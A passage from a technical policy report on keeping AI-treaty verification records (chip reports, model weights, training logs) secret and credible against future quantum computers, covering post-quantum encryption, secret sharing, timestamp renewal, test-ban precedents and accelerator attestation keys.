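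The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Models trained before the ban could therefore remain more capable than anything the parties may lawfully train. A rival that decrypted the weights of such a model would get the result of a forbidden training run without carrying one out, so inspectors would have no run to detect. Training logs would stay valuable too, because they reveal methods. Efficient methods are worth more under a limit on computing power, since a party that cheats could use them to achieve more with a few hidden chips. These secrets would lose value if researchers found ways to match the old models with small, lawful runs, but the parties can't know in 2029 whether that will happen.

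Military records stay sensitive for other reasons. A record of what an army ran on its accelerators could reveal its plans, its weaknesses or the targets it was studying. Blanco-Romero and colleagues put the secrecy lifetime of classified communications at more than 25 years, but operational records may need to stay secret for even longer. The United States kept the size of its 1961 nuclear stockpile secret until 1994, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons*, and a total reveals much less than an operational record.

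Chip locations are usually less sensitive because a large data centre is hard to hide from satellites. The National Academies similarly assume that the United States and Russia have already identified each other's nuclear weapon facilities. An itemised list that shows which rooms hold military machines, or where a state keeps a small reserve of chips, is more dangerous. The National Academies also warn that a list of every nuclear weapon's location could make a first strike more tempting, although submarines at sea reduce that danger for the largest nuclear powers. A state has no equally safe place for most of its accelerators. In the example treaty, a list of individual chips goes out of date within six years, but the building that houses them may remain a target for decades.

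Records of a model in use can also contain what its users typed, including medical details. Blanco-Romero and colleagues say health records need to stay secret for 25 to 50 years.

The table below lists the records roughly in order of the harm they could do, and shows how many years of secrecy each would lose if a quantum computer breaks the encryption at the start of 2036. All records date from the start of the year and use elliptic-curve key establishment. The lifetimes for AI and chip records are estimates from the terms of the example treaty, because the verification studies don't give any.

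| Record | Stays damaging for | Lost if made in 2029 | Lost if made in 2034 | Lost if made in 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and training logs, if the treaty halts progress | Until the treaty ends in 2059 | 23 years | 23 years | 20 years |
| Model weights and training logs, if AI keeps advancing | 3 years | None | 1 year | 3 years |
| Military workloads | 25 years | 18 years | 23 years | 25 years |
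| Users' medical details | 50 years | 43 years | 48 years | 50 years |
| Locations of individual chips | 6 years | None | 4 years | 6 years |

The losses in the last column are avoidable. If the second generation of accelerators uses post-quantum encryption from 2035, a record from 2039 loses nothing in 2036. The upgrade does not protect records from 2029 and 2034 that a rival has already copied.

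### Encryption for the first day

The most practical defence is to use post-quantum key establishment from the start. NIST's standard for this, ML-KEM, replaces the elliptic-curve exchange with one based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to Stern (2026), the NSA's CNSA 2.0 suite pairs the largest version, ML-KEM-1024, with AES-256.

ML-KEM-1024 adds about 3,100 bytes to a handshake, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic curve. Even if an accelerator opened a new session for every hourly report, the extra traffic would be only about 75 kilobytes a day. Post-quantum encryption is also already in wide use. By late October 2025, it protected most human-generated traffic with the network company Cloudflare, according to the company's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025).

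Cryptographers have had less time to test ML-KEM than elliptic curves. A theoretical attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 falls far short of breaking ML-KEM, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that the cryptographers who reviewed the attack encouraged hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. The usual hybrid combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, which protects a record if someone breaks ML-KEM before quantum computers arrive. Once they arrive, the elliptic curve gives no protection, so a record that must stay secret until 2054 depends on ML-KEM alone.

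A treaty could add a stronger second layer, because its parties know one another and meet in person. Inspectors could load a secret AES-256 key into each accelerator when they install it. This layer would send no public key over the network, so an attacker could not use Shor's algorithm against it. The software could mix each AES key with the ML-KEM secret, so that an attacker would need both. Keys for a million accelerators take up only 32 megabytes.

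The expenses are couriers, guards and secure loading. A single theft could also do lasting damage, because anyone who copied the list of keys in 2029 could use it for as long as the keys remained in service. Each accelerator could limit this damage by replacing its key every day with a hash of the old one and then erasing the old one. Someone who copied a key in 2033 could not then work out the keys used in 2032, although anyone who had copied the original list could still calculate every later key.

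The one-time pad does not rely on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. The sender and the recipient share a random key as long as the message, and the sender flips each bit of the message wherever the matching bit of the key is 1. The message 1011 with the key 0110 becomes 1101, and applying the key again restores it. An eavesdropper who sees 1101 learns only that the message had four bits, because exactly one key would turn each possible four-bit message into 1101, and all the keys are equally likely. No computer can learn more than that from 1101. This secrecy requires that the key be truly random and stay secret, and that nobody use any part of it twice.

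Rival states have relied on this method before. The direct line between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, carried teleprinter messages encrypted with one-time tapes. Each country made the tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital. This let both countries keep their cipher designs secret from each other, which would be just as useful in an AI treaty.

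The hotline carried short messages between two fixed points. Heavier use of one-time tape created a serious supply problem, and the NSA produced about 1.66 million rolls in 1955 alone. Modern storage makes the keys much easier to carry: the treaty's 263 billion reports, at 1,000 bytes each, would need 263 terabytes of key, which fits on 15 current tape cartridges at each end. The reports would also need an authentication code, because a one-time pad doesn't reveal whether someone has altered a message.

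A one-time pad is much less useful for an archive. If the inspectorate wants to read a record again in 2050, it has to keep a key the same length as the record and guard it just as carefully, so it could just guard the record itself. The method suits reports that the inspectorate reads once, because a rival's copy of the ciphertext is permanently unreadable after the inspectorate destroys its key.

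### Splitting a record between custodians

Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, suits an archive better. It divides a secret among several custodians so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. Like the one-time pad, it doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve.

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three custodians must be able to recover it. The arithmetic uses only the numbers 0 to 10 and starts again at 0 after 10. The owner picks a random multiplier, say 3, and gives custodian number *x* the share 7 + 3*x*. The shares are 10, 2 and 5. Any two shares determine a straight line, and the line's value at *x* = 0 is the secret. One share reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through it could have any of the eleven possible values at *x* = 0.

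Over 25 years, a spy might steal one share in 2031 and another in 2048. To guard against this, the custodians regularly refresh their shares by adding the values of a new random line that passes through zero, such as 4*x*, and erasing the old shares.

| Custodian | Old share (7 + 3*x*) | Added value (4*x*) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 7*x*, so the secret is still 7. A spy who combines custodian 1's old share with custodian 2's new one gets 10 instead of 7. Nobody has to rebuild the secret during a refresh. Each custodian can contribute a random line, so no single custodian knows the total added.

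Refreshing the shares can greatly reduce the risk of theft. Suppose a spy has an independent 2 per cent chance each year of stealing each custodian's share. Without refreshing, the spy has about a 35 per cent chance of collecting at least two shares within 25 years. With a refresh every year, the spy has to steal two shares in the same year, and the chance falls to about 3 per cent. The benefit would be smaller if the custodians used the same software or contractor, since one attack could then reach them all.

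Each share is as long as the secret, so three custodians need three times the storage. Sharing only a 32-byte AES key takes far less storage, but the secrecy of the record then also depends on AES. The parties must also protect the shares in transit. If custodians received them over elliptic-curve connections, a rival could record two shares, decrypt both in 2036 and rebuild the secret. A spy could also use recorded refresh messages to bring a stolen share up to date.

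The choice of custodians is partly political. If the inspected state, the inspectorate and a neutral country each hold a share of the key and any two shares can decrypt the records, the inspected state can't block an investigation, but it also can't stop the other two from reading its records in secret. If decryption requires all three shares, the inspected state can refuse, and it might do so to hide a violation.

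### Deleting records and keeping them on site

Deletion protects a record only if every copy is erased, and no state can verify that its rival has erased a file. Destroying the key can substitute for deletion if the record was encrypted with an AES-256 key delivered by courier, nobody kept a copy of the key, and AES remains secure. It does not protect records encrypted using elliptic-curve key exchange, because an attacker with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could recalculate the key from the recorded handshake.

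States can also create less sensitive data. The National Academies set out four levels of detail for declarations of nuclear weapons, from a single total to the serial number and location of every weapon. Under an AI treaty, states could similarly send totals to the inspectorate and keep itemised records at the data centre.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes this approach much further. Under its design, confidential data never leave the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. As in the fingerprinting proposal, the Verifier receives only hashes from network taps. When it challenges some of them, the Prover feeds the matching data into an isolated auditing environment inside the facility. Computers belonging to each side examine the same data, and a result leaves the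 environment only if the computers agree.

The Prover also monitors all outgoing data. Its equipment receives each optical signal, converts it to an electrical one and sends it out again, which removes any message hidden in the light or its timing. A dishonest Verifier's device could still leak data one bit at a time through deliberate errors, so Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on the number of faults. A rival that stored everything it received would have hashes and short verdicts, and a future quantum computer could not turn those into model weights.

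Arms control researchers have used the same idea to protect military secrets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) considers North Korea, which might refuse to declare its nuclear sites because the declaration would give the United States a list of targets if talks collapsed. In the proposed scheme, North Korea would first hand over only a commitment of 256 or 512 bits. The commitment is the top of a Merkle tree, which is built by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single value remains. North Korea could later reveal the record of one site and prove that it was in the original declaration without revealing the others.

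The values the Verifier has to keep are small. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, calculate that with 10,000 updates a day for thirty years, it would store about 22.3 gigabytes, including the answers to its challenges. In the AI treaty, a single 32-byte value could cover all the reports that a million accelerators produce in an hour, and thirty years of these values would take up about 8.4 megabytes. The commitments have to be hiding as well as binding.

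The Prover bears most of the cost, since it has to guard the taps and store the original traffic. If each accelerator exchanged an average of one megabyte a second with the outside world, a million of them would produce about 32 million terabytes a year. Tape for six years of this traffic would cost about $1 billion, or about 3 per cent of the price of a million H100s in 2025. Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Storage alone would exceed 1 per cent unless the Prover could regenerate some of the traffic exactly instead of keeping it.

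Keeping data on site also makes it harder to decide when to delete them. Cankaya wants old records kept so that better software can search them for violations that earlier checks missed. If the treaty let the Prover delete records after five years, data from the start of 2029 would be gone two years before a quantum computer arrived in 2036, but they would also be unavailable as evidence if cheating came to light in 2035.

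The Prover also holds the original data, though it has the most reason of any party to lose them. In Cankaya's design, a Prover that can't produce a record fails the challenge, but the inspectors may not be able to tell whether a fire that destroyed the record was accidental or deliberate. A backup elsewhere would reduce this problem, though it would also give a rival something to steal. The Prover could limit that risk by encrypting the backup with AES-256 and splitting the key between custodians, with couriers carrying the shares.

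## Keeping old signed records credible after a signature scheme fails

A digital signature does not record when it was made. A signed report usually contains a date, but the signer writes it, and anyone with the signing key can write a different one. This does little harm while only the chip holds the key. But once an attacker can calculate the signing key from the public key, every report the chip signed is open to doubt, even if the owner scrapped the chip years earlier.

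### Backdating and repudiation

Scher and Thiergart describe an accounting method in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, then shows that too few chip-hours remain for an illegal training run. Suppose a state carries out an illegal run of 10²⁴ operations in 2031, disguised as many small lawful jobs. At 40 per cent of full speed, 1,000 H100s would need about 29 days and would sign about 694,000 hourly reports. In 2037 the inspectors get better software and want to re-examine those reports.

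By then the state has a quantum computer that recovers an elliptic-curve key in 23 minutes, so it can recover all 1,000 keys in 16 days and sign a harmless report for each chip and hour. The inspectors have one set of reports and the state has another, and both pass the signature check. No mathematical test can show which set is older. A machine that took ten days per key would need 27 years to recover all the keys, which would make rewriting records on this scale impractical.

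Repudiation takes far less work, because a guilty state that calls the inspectors' reports forgeries only has to show that somebody could have forged them by 2037. It could strengthen that claim by publishing its own old signing keys. A rival could also fabricate a report of a 2031 violation by an innocent state, which could not prove that the report was new.

### Timestamping a tree of reports

The remedy is independent evidence that a report existed before anyone could forge its signature. An outside service can provide this with a timestamp, which is a signed statement that the report's hash existed at a particular time. If the inspectors' reports have timestamps from 2031 and the state's versions have none, the dispute is easy to settle. But a timestamp only shows when a report existed, so it can't reveal that a tampered chip signed a false one.

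The timestamping service could itself backdate documents. In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, then at the research company Bellcore, proposed a way to prevent this. Each new timestamp includes a hash of the previous one, so the service cannot insert a false timestamp without changing all the later ones, which its customers already hold. In 1993 they and Dave Bayer added hash trees, which let one timestamp cover many documents, and explained how to renew a timestamp before its cryptography fails. A company based on their work began publishing a weekly hash in the *New York Times* in 1995, so to backdate a document after that, a forger would have to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

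*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) is the internet standard for this kind of archive, and is meant for signed data that may have to be kept for 30 years or more. The archive hashes all its records into a Merkle tree, as in the proposal for North Korea's declaration, so only the root, the single value at the top, needs a timestamp.

With four reports, A, B, C and D, the archive hashes A and B together, hashes C and D together, and then hashes the two results to get the root. To prove later that C was in the tree, the archive supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The checker recalculates the root from these and compares it with the timestamped value. In our example treaty, a million reports an hour make a tree about 20 levels high, so the proof for one report is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The archive can also delete a sensitive report without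 weakening the proof for any other.

Gondrom and colleagues warn that an archive that timestamps encrypted files cannot change the encryption later without losing the proof, because the new ciphertext has a different hash. They also point out that someone might choose a different key or algorithm that decrypts the same file to something else. This is easy with a one-time pad. A treaty archive should therefore hash the readable report together with a long random number, and encrypt the report separately. It can then change the encryption without losing the proof, and the hash still hides the contents.

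### Renewal when a signature scheme weakens

The timestamp is itself a signature, so the archive has to renew it too. Before the timestamp's algorithm fails, the archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new one under a stronger algorithm. A checker in 2050 would start with the newest timestamp, which must still be secure. If it dates from 2044, it shows that the previous timestamp existed in 2044. The checker then needs to know only that the previous timestamp's algorithm was still secure in 2044, and so on back to 2031.

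This procedure, called timestamp renewal, takes little work because the archive does not have to read the reports again. It can collect thousands of old timestamps into a new tree and renew them all at once. It then only has to watch for weaknesses in the newest timestamp and its algorithms. Free software already does this, including Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, which supports renewal for both signatures and hash functions.

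Many timestamping services still use quantum-vulnerable signatures. For example, Namirial's *Switch timestamp generation algorithm to ECDSA* (2026) announced a move from RSA-2048 to ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme that is also quantum-vulnerable, to comply with European rules.

### Renewal when a hash function weakens

Adding a new timestamp to an old one is not enough if the old hash function fails. The chain of timestamps covers only the root of the hash tree, and only the old hash function connects that root to the reports. If an attacker can make a false report with the same hash as the original, the false report can replace the original without changing the root, and every later timestamp will support it equally well.

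The archive then needs hash-tree renewal. It goes back to every report, hashes it with a new function, hashes all of that report's earlier timestamps, and combines the two hashes. The combined values become the bottom level of a new tree, and the archive gets a new timestamp for the root. Including the earlier timestamps ties each report's new hash to the report's original date.

Hash functions usually weaken in stages. The easier attack, which usually comes first, is to create two files with the same hash. This helps only someone who prepares both files before submitting one, as a state that writes its own training logs could. Finding a second file that matches a report somebody else has already hashed is much harder. If the first attack appears in 2040, honest reports from 2031 are still safe for the time being, but the parties should immediately stop using that hash function for new reports.

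The web has been slow to abandon SHA-1, a weak hash function. Cryptographers published the first attack on it in 2005 and produced two files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. The companies that issue web certificates did not vote to end the last uses of SHA-1 signatures until January 2026 (Zacharopoulos, 2026, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC097*).

Hash-tree renewal would be a modest job for the treaty's signed reports. At 1,000 bytes each, the reports total 24 gigabytes a day. The nuclear test ban's monitoring network sends 36 gigabytes a day to its headquarters, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years of Nuclear Monitoring*. One modern tape drive, reading 400 megabytes a second, could read thirty years of the treaty's reports in about eight days.

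The original network traffic, which the inspected state stores, is a much bigger problem. If each accelerator generates one megabyte of traffic a second, reading six years of it would keep about 15,000 tape drives busy for a year. Having the network taps use two different hash functions from the first day, as Harack and colleagues suggest, would be far cheaper. If one function failed, the fingerprints from the other would already exist.

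### A renewal schedule for the example treaty

The first generation of accelerators may have to sign reports with elliptic curves until 2035, but the timestamping service could use post-quantum signatures from the start of the treaty. It needs only a few computers, which the parties can upgrade easily. Each report would then rely on the chip's weaker signature only until the next hourly timestamp. Timestamps cannot help if an attacker already has a chip's key and forges its reports as they are due.

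Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping at least two sets of evidence for the same data, using different hash functions and different timestamping services whose signature algorithms also differ. Their reason is that an algorithm may turn out to have failed before the public knew about it, a risk that matters a great deal between rival states. The schedule below follows their advice, with one service signing with the lattice-based ML-DSA and the other with the hash-based SLH-DSA. Their standard sets no fixed renewal interval, so the five-year interval is a judgement. Renewing on that schedule would keep staff practised and the software working even if no weakness appeared.

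| When | What the archive does | Data it has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour from the start of 2029 | Builds one tree with SHA-256 and one with SHA-3, then gets a post-quantum timestamp for each root | About 1 gigabyte of reports |
| Start of 2034, 2039, 2044, 2049 and 2054 | Renews the timestamps under the signature schemes that then look strongest | About half a gigabyte of timestamps |
| Soon after a credible attack on either signature scheme | Renews the timestamps early | At most half a gigabyte |
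| Soon after a credible attack on either hash function | Renews the hash trees | All reports so far, up to 263 terabytes |

The treaty would also have to settle who can order an early renewal. If the parties expect disputes after 2059, the renewals have to continue as long as the reports may serve as evidence.

Parties that start with ordinary elliptic-curve timestamps could lose a great deal by missing one renewal. Suppose they plan to renew these with a post-quantum scheme at the start of 2034, and a quantum computer arrives at the start of 2036. If they renew on time, or even a year late, they lose nothing. If they skip the renewal and wait for the next one in 2039, the new timestamps prove only that the reports existed in 2039, after a forger has had three years to make false reports with false timestamps. All 52.6 billion reports from the first generation of accelerators, a fifth of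 the treaty's total, then permanently lose their cryptographic proof of date.

With two post-quantum timestamps from the first day, the same omission costs nothing unless both signature schemes fail before the next renewal.

### Copies of the root in many hands

Timestamp renewal works only if the parties learn of a weakness in time. Copies of the roots protect the records even if every signature scheme has been secretly broken. Suppose the archive sends each hourly root to both main parties and five neutral states. If the inspectors and the accused state produce different reports in 2037 for the same chip and hour, each side must show that its report leads to the root the neutral states have held since 2031. Only one report can, as long as the hash function is secure. The result also depends on who kept the copies, but not on any signing key.

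An archive could still try to give different roots to different holders. To prevent this, each root can include the previous one, as in Haber and Stornetta's chain, and the holders can compare their latest values every day. If those match, all the earlier roots match too. The parties could agree to accept any root that at least five of the seven holders have on record. A forger would have to corrupt five holders, while a state that wanted to suppress a true root would have to make three of them lose or withhold it.

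The copies are small enough to keep on paper. At 50 to a page, thirty years of hourly roots would fill about 5,300 pages, and a state could lock a new batch in a vault every month. Paper is slow to search, but an intruder cannot change it over a network. Someone must still keep the reports themselves, since a lost report cannot be reconstructed from a root.

Designers of the nuclear test ban's monitoring network faced a similar question about relying on one institution. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, called for a closer look at whether the network's central data centre was a single point of failure.

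### Seismic stations in a rival's territory

Sandia had been working on the basic problem since well before the test ban treaty. To detect secret underground explosions, one state (the monitor) would place seismic instruments in another (the host). The monitor needed to know that the host had not altered the data, and the host needed to know that the instruments were sending home only seismic data. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a way to do both, called authentication without secrecy.

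In his example, the station adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit message and encrypts the resulting 64 bits with a secret key. The host has a different key that can decrypt messages but not encrypt them, so it can read each message before letting it out. If the host substitutes a random ciphertext, the chance that it decrypts to something ending in 16 zeros is one in 65,536. This does not work if both sides use the same key, because a host that can check messages can also forge them. The monitor could instead hand over each key after the message has left, but then the host would have to let the message out without reading it.

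A court or a neutral state also has to worry that the monitor might forge evidence. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) addresses this by linking two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it supplied. Nobody can forge a record undetectably unless all the parties collude, and no party acting alone can weaken the others' confidence in the records. That would stop a guilty state from discrediting old reports by publishing its own key. However, an AI treaty would need the channels to use schemes based on different mathematical problems, as well as separate key holders. Otherwise, one quantum computer could break every channel and forge records without any collusion.

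Simmons also found that signatures can hide messages. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery to a 1978 plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The plan required messages with signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. Some signature schemes include a random number, which a signer can replace with a secret message that anyone who knows the signing key can read. In the schemes Simmons examined in 1985, the hidden message could be as long as the open one.

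In the example treaty, a manufacturer that kept copies of its chips' keys could use this method against the chips' owner. At 32 bytes per signature, a million accelerators could leak about 280 gigabytes a year in their signed reports, enough to hold the weights of a large model. If the reports stay on site and only one signed root leaves each hour, the signatures can leak only about 280 kilobytes a year.

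The 1985 paper also includes a warning about new signature schemes. Simmons's most practical example used a scheme that Ong, Schnorr and Shamir had recently proposed. John Pollard broke the scheme in the week after Simmons presented the paper.

### How the test ban organisation signs its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not yet in force, but its organisation, the CTBTO, already runs most of a worldwide monitoring network. CTBTO (2025) reported that 301 of 321 planned stations were in place by mid-2025. The network is designed to make its data available to all member states. In 1996 a Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key signatures at all critical stations.

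*Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, by Crawford and Chadwick, describes how engineers built such a system from 1999. The paper does not name the organisation, but the description closely matches the CTBTO. Several member governments preferred the US signature standard DSA to RSA, because RSA can also encrypt data and they worried about exporting encryption technology. The designers wanted to split signing power mathematically among member states, but no practical method existed for DSA. Instead, a minimum number of officials had to approve the certificate that links each new public key to its station. The staff found the procedures burdensome, and many struggled to understand public-key cryptography.

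The CTBTO's original signature algorithms lasted less than twenty years. It adopted DSA in 1999, with keys of up to 1,024 bits and SHA-1 as the hash function. *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, a poster by Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues for the organisation's 2019 conference, explains that neither the key length nor SHA-1 was still adequate. The organisation planned a staged move to ECDSA, and in 2018, 13 years after the first published attack on SHA-1, it tested the new signatures at stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine. It also needed a new signing device, because the maker of its preferred one announced in 2017 that it was ending production. The preferred device cost more than €1,000, and its replacement cost €56.

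Old test ban data have some protection that does not depend on signatures. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) explains that analysts compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network. A large explosion sends waves to many stations, so a forger would have to invent matching data for all of them. National data centres also check the signatures independently of the central data centre in Vienna. An AI treaty could compare chip reports with readings from power meters and network taps, but these would give a less detailed check and would be in the same building as the chips, under the same state's control.

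The move to ECDSA fixed the old weaknesses but left the network vulnerable to quantum attacks. The CTBTO does not appear to have published a plan for post-quantum signatures. The agenda for its April 2026 course, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, covers creating keys and installing certificates for individual stations but has no post-quantum item. *Applicability of Quantum Technologies for the Enhancement of the CTBTO Verification Activities* (Sarmusokov, 2025) suggests quantum cryptography for protecting data in transit. That is a different technology, which uses quantum hardware to send keys, and it would not make old signatures credible again.

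Signature size could be an obstacle to any change. The system that Crawford and Chadwick describe left 40 bytes for the signature in each block of streamed data, but the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes. It is unclear whether the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, has a post-quantum plan for its own monitoring equipment. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, a Sandia paper by Coram, Hymel and colleagues for an IAEA meeting, already describes managing the keys for such equipment as a challenge.

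## Replacing attestation keys in chips already in use

Timestamps don't help a chip still in service when its signing key becomes breakable. The chip then needs a new key, and whether the parties can give it one depends on which parts of its security the manufacturer made permanent.

### The chain of trust

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how Nvidia's H100 proves what it is running. Nvidia has not published a full specification, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the design from scattered sources. Caliptra, an open design that does a similar job, is easier to examine. Its draft version 2.1 specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, lists engineers from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft among its contributors.

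When a Caliptra chip starts, it first runs code in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. This code receives the firmware with a list of the manufacturer's signing keys. It hashes the list and compares the result with a hash stored in the chip's fuses, which are tiny links that can change only once. If the two match, it uses keys from the list to check the firmware's signature. The list can hold up to four elliptic-curve keys, so if someone steals one, the manufacturer can revoke it with another fuse and sign with the next. The firmware also needs a signature from the chip's owner. In a treaty, the inspectorate could hold the owner's signing key, which would allow it to veto new firmware.

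The keys that sign reports come from a device secret, a random number in the fuses that is different for each chip. Caliptra derives them with a method called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). Each time the chip is about to run another piece of firmware, it calculates

next secret = HMAC(current secret, hash of the next piece of code)

where HMAC is a hash function that takes a secret key. The chip derives a key pair from each secret, and each key signs a certificate for the next one. Changing a single bit of the firmware changes every later key, so a chip running altered firmware can't sign with the honest firmware's key. Shor's algorithm does not threaten the derivation, which uses only hashes, but it does threaten any elliptic-curve keys that come out of it.

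The H100's chain is shorter. Nvidia burns a private elliptic-curve identity key into each chip, keeps the public key and destroys all other copies of the private one. It also issues a certificate for the identity key. At every full reset, the chip generates an attestation key and signs a certificate for it with the identity key.

The last part is the verifier, software that sends the chip a fresh random number and gets back a signed report containing it, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The verifier follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root, checks that none has been revoked, and compares the firmware hashes with Nvidia's reference values. Nvidia runs this as an online service, and Nertney also mentions local verification for isolated sites, where the revocation data may be out of date. Rival states would probably each want their own verifier. They should also archive the chip's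 original report and certificates, not just the verifier's result, so they can recheck the evidence later.

| Link | Job | Can anyone change it after manufacture? |
|---|---|---|
| Boot code in read-only memory | Checks the firmware's signature | No |
| Fused hash of the manufacturer's firmware keys | Limits who can sign firmware | No, but the manufacturer can revoke one key and use another on the same list |
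| Firmware | Runs the chip and produces its reports | Yes, with a signed update |
| Device secret | Seed for the chip's keys | No, but a Caliptra owner can twice add random data that changes the later keys |
| Identity key | Endorses the chip's other keys | No |
| Attestation key | Signs reports | Yes, in Caliptra it changes with the firmware |
| Manufacturer's certificate | Links the identity key to the manufacturer | The manufacturer can revoke it, and an inspectorate can issue its own for the same key |
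| Verifier | Checks reports | Yes, it is ordinary server software |

### Algorithms in current chips and new standards

The H100's identity key uses ECDSA on P-384, a 384-bit elliptic curve. Its confidential mode also needs a host processor with similar features, such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. AMD signs SEV-SNP reports with ECDSA on P-384 and the certificates above them with RSA-4096. Intel signs TDX reports with ECDSA on the smaller P-256 curve. Intel's service can verify the TDX report and forward the accelerator's evidence to Nvidia's verifier. Forging evidence for the whole server would require breaking keys from two manufacturers, but Shor's algorithm works against both.

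Standards bodies have moved faster than chip makers. SPDM is the protocol a device uses to prove its identity and report its firmware to the rest of a server. In 2024, DMTF, the industry body that develops SPDM, planned to add post-quantum algorithms in the fourth quarter or later, and named signatures as the immediate need. PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management* dates the resulting version, SPDM 1.4, to May 2025. That version supports ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for key establishment.

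Caliptra signs each certificate twice, once with ECDSA P-384 and once with ML-DSA-87, the largest version of ML-DSA. For firmware, it combines ECDSA with either ML-DSA-87 or LMS, a hash-based scheme. In slides about version 2.0, CHIPS Alliance (2025) already described its DICE support as quantum resilient. But the 2.1 specification is unfinished. Its detailed certificate tables still list only ECDSA, and according to a note, the fuse map needs updating.

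Many servers also contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that can sign reports about the machine's startup. Nvidia uses one to hold the attestation key in its network switch trays. In March 2026 the Trusted Computing Group, the industry group responsible for TPMs, published a version of its specification that allows ML-DSA attestation keys (*New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks*, 2026). The group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* identifies the further profile a TPM must meet to count as ready for post-quantum cryptography. wolfSSL's *wolfTPM Post-Quantum Cryptography Release* announces software that is useful only with a TPM that implements the new specification.

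There is less evidence about actual processors. Ronak Singhal, a chief architect at Intel, called post-quantum resilience a goal for Intel platforms "in the coming years", according to StorageNewsletter. It is unclear whether any AI accelerator on sale in late 2026 signs its reports with a post-quantum scheme. The number of keys per system is also growing. The abstract of an Nvidia talk at the CC Summit (2026) describes the challenge of attesting dozens of accelerators, processors and switches in one Vera Rubin rack as a single system. Such a rack is fully protected only when every device in it has a post-quantum key.

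### Four signature schemes compared

The table compares ECDSA with three post-quantum alternatives. SLH-DSA-256s is the slower, more compact version of SLH-DSA at its highest security level, and the LMS figures use Caliptra's settings. The last two columns apply to our example treaty, in which a million accelerators sign 8.76 billion hourly reports a year.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Work per signature | One year of hourly signatures | One year of daily signatures |
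|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | Low | 0.84 TB | 0.04 TB |
| LMS | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes | A few hundred hashes, after building a tree with about 25 million | 14.2 TB | 0.6 TB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Low, but variable: about four attempts on average | 40.5 TB | 1.7 TB |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 bytes | 29,792 bytes | About 3 million hashes | 261 TB | 10.9 TB |

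Speed is hardly a problem at one report an hour, since a small security controller that computes a million hashes a second would need about three seconds for an SLH-DSA signature. The schemes differ more in how they can fail. An ECDSA signer that uses the same random number for two different messages reveals its private key. ML-DSA depends on the newer mathematics of structured lattices. SLH-DSA is slow and its signatures are large, but it relies only on hash functions and the signer doesn't need to keep a record between signatures.

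LMS also relies only on hash functions, but the signer must keep track of which keys it has used. An LMS key is a tree of one-time keys, none of which may sign two different messages. In Caliptra's version, a one-time key has 51 secret values, and the signer hashes each one 15 times to form a chain. The signer writes the message's hash as 48 digits from 0 to 15 and adds a three-digit checksum, so that each digit has its own chain. For a digit of 9, the signer reveals the value after nine hashes. Anyone can hash that value again to get the values for 10 to 15, so without the checksum a forger could raise the digit. Raising message digits lowers the checksum, so the forger would also have to work backwards along a chain, which nobody can do.

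If the signer reuses the key and the second message has a 4 where the first had a 9, the forger has every value from 4 upwards at that position. The same happens across all 51 chains, including the checksum, so the forger only needs to find a message whose digits all fall within the exposed ranges. A rough calculation for Caliptra's settings suggests this would take on the order of a hundred billion attempts, or minutes on one modern graphics processor.

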